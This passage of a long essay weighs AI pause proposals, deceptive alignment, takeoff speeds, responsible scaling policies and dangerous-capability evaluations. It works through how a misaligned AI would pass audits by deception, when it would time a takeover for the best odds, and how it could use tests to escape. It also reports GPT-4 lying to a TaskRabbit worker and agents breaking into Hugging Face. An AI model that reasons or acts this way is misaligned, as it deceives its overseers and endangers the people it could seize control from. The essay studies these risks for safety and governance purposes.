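The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to overpower them, that reason disappears. Its makers should therefore expect good behaviour in testing whether or not it has the goals they intended.

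*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives three conditions for "deceptive alignment", in which training produces a model that only pretends to share its trainers' goal. The model has to care about what happens after the current round of training. It has to understand that training is selecting it for a particular goal, and roughly what that goal is. And it has to expect that the threat of retraining will eventually go away, so that pretending now helps it later. A model that fails any one of these conditions would have no reason to pretend. But a more capable model is more likely to meet the second, because it is more likely to understand its own situation.

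A small calculation shows what deception does to an audit. Suppose that auditors think there is a 10% chance that a new system has dangerous goals. If a safe system always passes their test and a dangerous one passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02.

If a dangerous system recognises the test and always passes, its chance of passing rises from 0.2 to 1, and the probability that a system that passed is dangerous is 10%, the same as before the audit. Running the test 200 times would not help, yet the developer would still have a certificate.

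A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of FLI's letter suggested that auditors can show a system is safe by showing that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, even though they do not yet have a test that shows its goals are good. This is sensible, and for weak systems it may be all the safety anyone needs. It fails if a system becomes capable enough to do serious harm, because then only its goals make it safe. It also fails if a system underperforms on purpose, which is Mowshowitz's worry about the tests on GPT-4. Researchers have since measured models recognising that they are being tested, though exploiting a test takes much more than recognising it.

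The system could also act before the audit is over. Another person in the same discussion thought that if an AI ever got out of control and killed everyone, it would probably be one that its developer had never released. Auditors test a system by running it, often with access to tools to see how it uses them, and a system able to break out of a laboratory could use the test to escape. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the system on isolated computers, but then they have to be sure that the isolation works against something that may be better at breaking into computers than they are.

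### Fast takeoff, sudden takeover and hard alignment

Yudkowsky's position consists of separate claims that a person can accept or reject one at a time, though people often treat it as a single belief in an overnight catastrophe.

| Claim | What it means | Premises of the pause that it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or months | Warning, if the pause waits for an alarming system to appear |
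| Sudden takeover | An AI system seizes lasting control before people get a warning they can act on | Detection and correction |
| Hard alignment | Getting a superhuman system to pursue the intended goals takes many years of research | Speed |

These claims don't directly concern whether laboratories would comply with the pause. If alignment takes thirty years and training resumes after six months, the plan would fail even if every laboratory stopped on the day FLI asked.

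Yudkowsky has long argued that takeoff could be fast, but the case in his TIME article depends on sudden takeover and hard alignment. Takeoff can be slow and takeover still sudden. Imagine an AI system whose abilities improve a little every year. In year one it would have a 5% chance of success if it tried to seize control, and the chance rises by five points a year. Suppose that the outcomes are worth the following amounts to the system, given its goals:

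- 100 if it takes control;
- 40 if it carries on doing its job;
- 0 if it tries and fails, because people shut it down.

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and not trying at 40. It then does better by trying only when its chance of success is above 40%. If that chance first exceeds 40% in year nine, at 45%, people see eight years of smooth progress and perfect behaviour, and then the takeover happens in an afternoon. The system might wait even longer, because its chances keep improving.

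Changing one number in this example gives the best reason to expect small failures first. Companies often replace their models, sometimes within months. If the system expects its developer to replace it next year with a model that has different goals, continuing its job may be worth only 3 instead of 40. Then even a 5% chance of a successful takeover is worth taking in year one. Such an attempt fails 19 times out of 20, which gives people a clear warning while the system is still weak. Systems that misjudge their chances would also give warnings, as would systems that cause damage without attempting a takeover. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and people survived to investigate and tighten their rules.

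A sudden takeover with no earlier failures would require the first dangerous systems to be patient as well as hostile. They might be, for example if they expected their successors to share their goals. But anyone who is confident that there will be no smaller disasters has to explain why every earlier system would hold back. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the economy over several years before any system could take over, is among those who think people will get more practice with dangerous systems than Yudkowsky expects.

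Failed takeover attempts by earlier models help only if people learn the right lesson from them. After a failed attempt, a developer could train the next model until it stops making attempts that get caught. That might remove the motive, or it might only teach the model to wait for better odds, and the developer would see the same good behaviour in both cases. Someone who expects useful warnings must therefore still show that the lessons would carry over to later models, and someone who expects none must explain why developers could not tell the two outcomes apart.

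### Why Soares signed and Yudkowsky did not

Soares was MIRI's executive director in 2023 and shared most of Yudkowsky's fears, but he signed FLI's letter. According to Mowshowitz, Soares thought the letter was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough, and he agreed more with the TIME article.

Soares's earlier views fit this choice. Before the letter appeared, he had argued that the leading laboratories should stop work on making AI more capable, and that any one of them would help by stopping even if the others carried on. He also distinguished research that many people can do at once from research that has to happen in order. Many engineers can check different parts of a system at the same time, but a new theory may need one insight before anyone can look for the next. He thought alignment was short of the second kind of research, which extra staff cannot speed up. On that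 view, six more months would help a little.

Soares also seems to have had slightly more hope than Yudkowsky. In a passage quoted in the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he wrote that having to master general intelligence before working with it was not enough to destroy his hope. He was troubled that nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and that most people would not see the need until too late. More time would help with these problems only if researchers used it differently.

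Yudkowsky agreed that a short pause would be an improvement. His concern was the message the public would take from the letter. His friends had reported that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) He thought those people deserved to hear how bad things were, and that nobody should tell them six months would fix it. One commenter asked whether a weaker step that the world will take isn't better than a stronger one it never takes, especially if the first makes the second easier. That is a fair question, and mainly a political one, because a modest request can either build support for a larger one or leave people thinking they have dealt with the problem.

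Soares could sign in good conscience because "at least 6 months" does not exclude thirty years. A careful reader in 2023 could therefore take the letter to mean a pause lasting until developers had shown their systems to be safe, but this does not show that FLI had asked for one. Yudkowsky, an equally careful reader, took FLI to be asking for a six-month moratorium. If FLI had stated the safety condition explicitly, Yudkowsky would have had no reason to complain about the pause's length, since by his own estimate it would have lasted for decades. He would still have objected that FLI had no means of enforcing it.

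FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, calls for a prohibition with explicit conditions for lifting it, rather than a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the ban should stay until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

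### MIRI's proposals since 2023

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the TIME article's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want governments to gather the most powerful chips where an international authority can watch them. They suggest setting the limit as low as eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, so that owning nine without supervision would be a crime. They would also ban publishing research on making AI more powerful and efficient, because better methods would let people get around a limit on chips.

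MIRI's governance researchers turned these ideas into a treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller runs above a lower threshold. The research group Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new limit is about a twentieth of the one FLI proposed in 2023. One reason to set it lower is that better training methods now let developers get much more out of the same compute. People could keep using many existing AI systems.

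The draft relies heavily on chip tracking because it does not assume that its members will trust one another. Governments would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. This is a much more serious answer to the compliance problem than anything in FLI's letter, but it is also far more intrusive. Even a few racks of computers would be subject to inspection, and governments would have to police what scientists study as well as what companies build. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

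The halt would last until AI development can go ahead without the risks of extinction, war and misuse that it is meant to prevent, rather than for a set number of months. Yudkowsky and Soares think meeting that condition may require better scientists as well as more time. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would first make people smarter, for example by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and then leave alignment to the smarter people.

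Nobody knows how to upload a mind. Genetic changes might come sooner, but a child born with them would need twenty years or more to become a researcher. A halt on these terms would probably last for decades, and it would have to survive many changes of government in every important country. A commenter on the strategy update wondered whether people worried about AI should work on uploading instead of seeking international cooperation to gain time. But uploading and cooperation both take a long time, and without cooperation the AI companies could build dangerous AI first.

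## Why many who expect gradual progress want a later pause or none

People who expect AI to improve gradually have a better reason than Yudkowsky to think a pause could work, because they expect to see danger coming and to survive their mistakes. Many of them still rejected the pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for. If warnings will come before a catastrophe, laboratories can keep working until a warning comes, and a halt in March 2023 would have used up time and goodwill on systems that were not yet dangerous.

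### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3% annual growth, which is roughly normal, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so everyone would notice AI transforming the economy before the most explosive growth began. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, though he expected the whole process to take only a few years.

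He argued that before people build an extremely capable AI, they will build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. By the time the extremely capable AI arrived, the world would already be in upheaval, governments would be paying attention, and researchers would have practised on strong systems.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also said that chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano's essay had answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for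 being useful, whereas companies work hard to make each AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky also doubted that world output would give any warning. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulators would take as long as before to approve it, so economic output would hardly change. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

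He has a point about the measure, but it weakens the case for gradualism less than it seems to. A pause needs something alarming to happen before something irreversible does, and alarming things can happen while the economy grows at its usual rate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, long before any four-year doubling of world output. FLI's plan depends instead on whether early incidents resemble the later danger closely enough for people to learn from them how to prevent it.

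Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. With those odds, he had to plan for both a fast and a slow takeoff.

### What Christiano thought of a pause

Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that AI developers were unprepared for very powerful systems and that the safest course in an ideal world would be to stop immediately until they were ready. He also thought the risk from 2023 systems was low enough that a company could justify continuing, as long as it had a good plan for detecting and responding to rising danger.

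He supported a pause only if it was worldwide, lasting and enforced, and covered the production of some computing hardware as well as training. He thought such a pause would reduce the risk more than anything companies were likely to do voluntarily, but doubted that governments would agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure whether halting large training runs in the West alone would help at all. Chip production would continue, so development could catch up quickly afterwards, and some of the work would move to countries with looser rules.

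He favored a middle course between a pause and no pause, in which governments would adopt rules that often caused pauses in practice. A government might, for example, require better security before anyone trained a larger model, so a company that needed a year to improve its security would have to wait a year. Governments might also limit how fast training compute could grow. Like FLI, he wanted safety before scale. He mainly disagreed about where to start, since he would have let training continue in 2023 and made the next steps harder to take.

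Christiano spent much of that year promoting responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. He thought that very good policies, backed by international rules, could cut the risk of catastrophe about tenfold. A sceptic commenting on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called this figure "wild". The sceptic thought that most of the uncertainty lay in how hard alignment is, and that a few extra years would probably not change the outcome. They estimated that even a strong treaty would lower the risk only from about 60% to 50%, but withdrew that estimate in a note added in March 2026.

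Christiano replied that if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, good policies would produce a much longer pause. He also thought that a multi-trillion-dollar industry forced to wait for years would put perhaps a thousand times more effort into safety than one that was barely trying. Neither had data on how much effort alignment needs. The sceptic moved some way towards Christiano's view, at first estimating that a thousandfold increase in effort could cut the risk by about 5% and later raising that to about 20%.

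### The September 2023 debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about an AI pause on the EA Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Scott Alexander, who summarised it, noted that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. He thought people had signed FLI's letter to show support for various stronger or more precise positions, and that the letter was a compromise position nobody really held.

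Alexander thought a six-month pause would change little because companies probably needed longer than that to prepare their next large models anyway. Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 supports this view.

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, argued against any pause. She agreed with Yudkowsky that a fast takeoff would be extremely dangerous, and thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from that scenario. But she believed progress would be gradual without interference, and that a pause could make it sudden.

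Belrose's main argument was that engineers learn by building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. During a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models up to GPT-4's level, and she thought GPT-4 already did roughly what its makers wanted. Her evidence was the period before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and worked mostly on theory. She thought little of that theory had been useful and some had been misleading. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, objected that some of the early theory, including parts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had anticipated where the field later went.

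That history is suggestive, but the situation was very different. In 2019 researchers had almost nothing to experiment on, whereas in a pause that began in 2023 they would have had GPT-4. Few people outside OpenAI had studied it in any depth, and even its makers could not explain most of what happened inside it. Researchers surely had years of useful work to do on that one model. Belrose's argument gets stronger the longer the pause lasts, since researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from GPT-4 about stronger systems.

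She was also more optimistic than most about alignment. Engineers can read and change every number in an AI model, whereas a parent cannot look inside a child's brain and adjust it. During training, a program calculates how a tiny change to each number would affect the model's score, then shifts all the numbers slightly to improve the score. Belrose argued that a secret plan to commit murder would use some of a model's capacity without helping its score, so training would tend to remove the plan.

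This works only if the hidden goal affects the score, but a deceptively aligned model could score as well as an honest one. Belrose thought that training favours simple solutions and that an honest model is simpler than a scheming one. Others in the debate doubted this, and the summary left the point unresolved.

Finally, she objected that any pause governments were likely to adopt would be worse than the one supporters imagined. Some countries would stay out, and the researchers who cared least about safety would move there or work for illegal laboratories that rented computers abroad. If governments did enforce a worldwide ban, she feared they would need powers that could lead to permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a temporary pause might never end, as has happened with moratoria on other technologies.

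Alexander disagreed about the tyranny because he expected an AI treaty to be too weak to work, as climate treaties have been. But he did worry about never getting AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that without AI civilisation would collapse or decline badly within a century at more than 50%. These guesses explain why someone who takes the danger seriously might want short pauses at well-chosen moments rather than one long one.

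### The compute overhang

Gradualists' most common objection was that a pause creates a *compute overhang*, a buildup of unused computing power that allows a larger jump in AI capabilities afterwards. If people learn to control AI by handling each small improvement as it arrives, a pause could replace the small improvements with one large one.

How large depends on how fast compute was growing. The Future of Life Institute put GPT-4's training compute at 7,000% more than GPT-3's, which makes it about 71 times as much. OpenAI released the two models a little under three years apart, so the compute grew by roughly four and a half times a year. Suppose that the largest training run in the world grows fivefold every year, and that during a pause companies keep gathering chips at the same rate without using them for larger runs. After t years they could train a model with 5^t times the compute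 of the largest model from before the pause:

- after six months, 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2 times;
- after three years, 5^3 = 125 times.

FLI estimated that GPT-4 took eight times as much compute as the next closest model, a jump more than three times the size of the 2.2-fold one that a six-month pause would allow. That overhang is therefore a poor reason to reject the letter's request for a six-month pause. A long pause that ends overnight faces a serious objection, because developers could attempt the 125-fold jump, which is larger than the whole distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4, without building anything in between.

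The calculation depends heavily on which kinds of progress continue during the pause. Belrose cited an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, another participant in the debate, estimated that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The table applies these rates to pauses of both lengths.

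| What continues during the pause | Growth per year | Jump after six months | Jump after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper, but companies spend no more on them | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 2.3 times |
| Companies gather compute at the old rate | 5 times | 2.2 times | 125 times |
| Companies gather compute at the old rate and training methods improve | 12.5 times | 3.5 times | About 2,000 times |

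Most of the fivefold growth comes from companies spending more, and a pause might slow that down. Larsen pointed out that GPT-4 had made it easier for OpenAI to raise money. If OpenAI could not build a successor for three years, investors would have less reason to pay for bigger data centres, and the result could be closer to the first row than the second. But companies could still sell access to their existing models and buy chips to run them. A fixed end date would also make the overhang worse by giving companies a reason to stockpile chips, since investors would know when their money would start to pay off.

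Governments could also end the pause gradually. After a three-year pause that left a 125-fold overhang, they could raise the limit on training runs fivefold each year, and each new model would be no bigger a step than before the pause. But the overhang would never shrink, and companies would press governments to let them use the spare compute. If governments raised the limit 25-fold each year instead, developers would catch up with the old trend in another three years, but each step would involve twice as many doublings of compute as usual. Belrose expected politics to make any such schedule hasty or haphazard. She also noted that cheaper chips make existing models more capable even without new training, because a model does better when it can try many answers and check them.

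The calculation also leaves out what people learn during the pause. A 2.2-fold jump could be safer than the gradual path if researchers had spent the six months learning how to examine GPT-4's internal workings, and more dangerous if they had just waited. Larsen, who did not oppose strict regulation, thought a short pause was useful only if governments used it to set up lasting controls.

### A pause just before the danger

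If a pause has a limited length, its timing matters. Alexander called waiting to pause until developers are about to build a dangerous system a "surgical pause". Alignment researchers would then spend the pause studying models nearly as capable as the one they feared.

Alexander gave an example in which the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The best pause would last just under two years, which would give the most time for safety research while keeping the West ahead. A single leading laboratory could pause this way without a treaty or its rivals' agreement. OpenAI had promised something similar, though Alexander was not sure how far to believe such promises.

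The case for waiting assumes that a month of work near the danger is more useful than a month of work long before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies this premise to safety research, which could run experiments on very powerful systems, and to regulation. It also points out that the premise is not enough, because the benefits of a slow takeoff must outweigh the benefits of having more years before takeoff begins.

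Timing a surgical pause requires knowing how soon a dangerous system could be built and how far ahead the leading laboratory is, and nobody knows either. If a laboratory pauses for two years because it thinks it has a two-year lead, but the lead is really one year, a rival overtakes it halfway through and may build the dangerous system without the precautions. If it stops a year too early, it spends its whole lead studying models too weak to teach it much, then has to take the dangerous step with a competitor alongside. If it stops a month too late, everyone may already be dead. Because stopping late is so much worse than the other mistakes, a careful laboratory would stop early, and the less it knew, the earlier it would stop. With enough uncertainty, a surgical pause could begin almost as soon as the one FLI wanted.

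### A pause triggered by a test

Developers could use test results to decide when to pause instead of guessing a date. An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to take a specified precaution, or to stop, if a test shows a specified capability. Responsible scaling policies consist largely of such promises.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, argued in 2023 that these policies were pauses done properly. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. Someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which Hubinger thought was unrealistic for the time being. He also thought companies would more readily promise to give up something later than give up something now, and that once most companies had made such promises,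 governments could turn them into law.

Hubinger acknowledged a gap in his plan. Testing what a model could do would be enough for weak systems, but nobody knew how to show that a model able to take over would not try to. He hoped researchers would come to understand models' inner workings well enough to show this in time. If they did not, the policies would block further scaling until they did. Aguirre replied that a company judging whether it has met its own condition is still under pressure from competitors. That objection applies most strongly at this point, when a company would lose the most by stopping.

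Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who wrote a paper on "coordinated pausing" with Jide Alaga, tried to address competition between developers. He explained the idea in *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (Jamali, 2023), an interview for the radio programme Marketplace Tech. If one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, all the leading developers stop work on similar models until they can show that theirs are safe. To test whether a model could copy itself across the internet and cover its own costs, for example, evaluators would break the task into parts, such as opening a bitcoin wallet or solving a CAPTCHA, and see how many the model could complete.

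Schuett thought his plan was more realistic than FLI's, and he was not fully convinced that FLI's would have been a good idea. Under his plan, developers would have to pause only if there was evidence of danger, the length of a pause would depend on the problem, and there could be several pauses rather than one. Developers probably could not sign a contract with one another to pause, because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. They might instead all hire the same auditor and each agree to pause when the auditor told them to. He wanted governments to enforce the plan eventually.

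Coordinated pausing gives a developer less reason to hide a bad test result than a policy that binds one company does, because the developer's rivals would have to stop too. But it also gives every developer a reason to dispute the others' test results, and Schuett conceded that the tests involve some subjective judgement.

### The record of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter precautions at each level, and listed test results that would move a model up to ASL-3. Christiano praised these thresholds because they tied specific actions to specific results. He put the chance that they would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%.

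The testers deliberately set a low bar for judging a model able to do a task. According to one person who had helped write the testing method, a 10% success rate was enough, and evaluators were to spend about $1,000 of computing on each task to avoid underestimating the model. At ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to make its models hard enough to steal that criminals would probably fail and even a government would have to spend heavily. Before going beyond ASL-3, the company had to define the next level, publish tests for it and get its board's approval.

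Anthropic also planned to test again whenever "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. Some people thought this gap was too wide and that a model could pass through a dangerous level between two tests. A six-month pause would allow a jump in effective compute of about 3.5 times, which is less than Anthropic's fourfold gap. It would therefore be hard to accept that gap and also reject FLI's six months because of the overhang.

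Critics in 2023 thought Anthropic's policy was weakest on the most important points. It only outlined what the company would do at ASL-4, and it let the company depart from its limits if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. Christiano himself noted that Anthropic could change the policy by getting its board's approval and publishing the new version, and he wanted independent people to oversee such changes.

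In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a real argument for this exception, because if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous system from somebody who takes fewer precautions. But the exception removes the pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

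The pledge had lasted about two and a half years. Its end counts strongly against relying on a promise that a company can rewrite. It does not refute the idea of a test that triggers a pause, because a rule that governments imposed on every developer would not need an exception for competitors. Christiano wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that companies were unlikely to adopt them universally. He hoped they would make regulation easier by showing lawmakers what precautions were possible. Opponents feared that lawmakers would take the policies as proof that the companies had the risks under control.

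Many of the policies' supporters also had ties to the industry. Hubinger worked for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who spent months promoting the policies and thought the world was unprepared for advanced AI, disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to prefer rules that do not depend on a company's good intentions, but not to dismiss the supporters' arguments, which Christiano shared.

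### How much depends on the tests

All these alternatives let training continue until somebody recognises a danger. A simple formula shows how much they depend on that. Suppose tests catch a share d of dangerous systems in time, and developers and governments deal successfully with a share h of those they catch. The share of the original risk that remains is

1 − d × h.

If tests catch 90% of dangerous systems and people handle all of those well, 10% of the risk remains, which matches Christiano's tenfold reduction. If people handle only half of them well, 55% remains, so the policies cut the risk by less than half. If people respond perfectly but the tests catch only half the dangerous systems, 50% remains.

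Christiano was more worried about the response than the tests. Yudkowsky had raised the same concern in their 2021 chat, pointing to governments that barely changed how they approved vaccines during the Covid pandemic. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion added that a halt takes time to arrange, since thousands of people have to stop work, companies have to keep their models from leaking and governments have to agree on rules. If that takes four months and compute is growing fivefold a year, a developer could in that time train a model with 1.7 times the compute of the one that failed the tests. A pause that had already started would avoid this delay.

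A conditional pause needs good tests too, but it differs most from an if-then commitment when a test is missing. Suppose nobody knows how to measure whether a model could persuade a laboratory's staff to give it their passwords. Under an if-then commitment, training continues because no result triggers a pause, whereas under a conditional pause, training stays stopped while researchers work on the test, because the developer cannot show that its model is safe. Schuett told Jamali that the lack of good, reliable evaluations was probably the main obstacle to his own proposal, and that only a few dozen people knew how to run them.

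Christiano argued that imperfect tests are good enough if developers have a standard that flags unsafe systems more than 90% of the time, even if it sometimes flags safe ones too. This is much easier than classifying every system correctly, and a developer could do it by treating every missing or doubtful test as a failure. The sceptic in the comments thought 90% was too low and noted that the higher the figure, the longer the pause would have to be. Under a strict enough standard, a company that promised to stop only when a test failed would have to stop immediately, because it could not yet pass.

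## Can dangerous capabilities be detected before they do harm?

In 2023, Schuett complained about the lack of reliable tests. Companies, governments and outside groups have run far more tests since then, and the AI incidents of 2026 show how long people took to notice when something went wrong. This evidence helps assess two of the plan's assumptions, that a pause starts in time (warning) and that tests reveal danger in time (detection).

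### ARC's test of GPT-4

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help, because people would struggle to switch off a system that can copy itself from computer to computer. According to OpenAI, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud computer with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

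ARC also tested parts of the problem separately. It asked GPT-4 to make sensible plans, install another language model on a new server, hide its traces, and trick a particular person with a phishing email (a fake message meant to obtain a password). GPT-4 falsely told the TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight during a test of whether it could hire people. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

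OpenAI admitted that ARC could not fine-tune the model (give it extra training for these tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. In a warning published with the model, OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final version.

Mowshowitz objected that ARC tested an earlier version of the model, did too little to turn it into an agent, and began after OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it, so if the model had been dangerous to run, it would already have been running for months by the release. A developer has to test several times, because a test during training misses later improvements and a test at the end comes after the risk of training.

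ARC's testing team later became a separate organisation, METR, and did part of the missing work. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 (two of them on the released version) and one on Anthropic's Claude. They set each agent twelve tasks that they thought were easier than spreading unaided. A system that could spread unaided should manage most of them, so failing them is good evidence that it can't. When an agent refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal, because the researchers were measuring what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do.

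The agents finished only the easiest tasks. One, assigned to phish a student who had agreed to be the target, researched a different person with the same name. The evidence is limited because the 48 runs work out to one attempt per agent per task, and an agent that can do something one time in five fails a single attempt 80% of the time. Still, the agents were so far from spreading by themselves that the assumption that warning signs would come before harm probably held in 2023, at least for this danger, and a pause that spring would have started in time.

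Kinniment and colleagues did not extend that reassurance to the next generation of models. They did not think their tests could rule out self-replication in a model with 100 times the effective compute, unless its developer also tested it during training. Under Anthropic's plan to test at every fourfold increase, a model would be tested three times during a hundredfold increase, at 4, 16 and 64 times. The worry was reasonable, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since found fast increases in models' self-replication abilities, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

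### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

If abilities arrive in jumps, testing one model is a poor guide to what the next can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, argues that some do. It lists abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. OpenAI took the same view of GPT-4, writing that new capabilities "often emerge" in more powerful models.

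Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that a model gets each step right with probability p. It then finishes the task with probability p^10:

- if p is 50%, it succeeds 0.1% of the time;
- if p is 80%, it succeeds 11% of the time;
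- if p is 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time;
- if p is 97%, it succeeds 74% of the time.

Skill at each step improves smoothly, but someone who records only finished tasks sees almost no progress and then a leap. Schaeffer's point helps testers, who can count completed steps and see the improvement coming. The leap can still be dangerous when harm requires every step to succeed, just as a burglar must open all ten locks on a vault to steal anything.

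METR mainly measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. By METR's figures, the time horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This growth is fast but fairly regular. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates from METR's data that the length of task models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, somebody who tests every six months should expect each result to be about 2.7 times the last.

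AISI's own measurements have been less regular. It tests models on finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and in November 2025 it estimated that the length of task they could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A government planning its defences would have allowed for growth of about 2.8 times over the next year under the first estimate, and 5.9 times under the second. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

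AISI also recorded a jump in capability between versions of a single model. It runs two simulated attacks on small company networks, one of them 32 steps long. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not released a new model in between. A certificate for one version may therefore be weak evidence about a later version with the same name, the problem ARC had with GPT-4.

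The largest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 with 135 unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best model at the time scored 0.5%. That spring the blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, was surprised that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and on 3 September the foundation announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the same standard setup.

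On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. That software added 37 points, which fits Mowshowitz's warning about plug-ins.

### Why a high score is not a takeover

None of these results shows that an AI could seize control of anything. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles, with no opponent who adapts to the player. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to them. AISI acknowledges that its results do not show how the same abilities would work against defended real-world systems. METR's horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, and a takeover would presumably require completing many of them in a row. If it required ten, a system with a 50% chance of success at each would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

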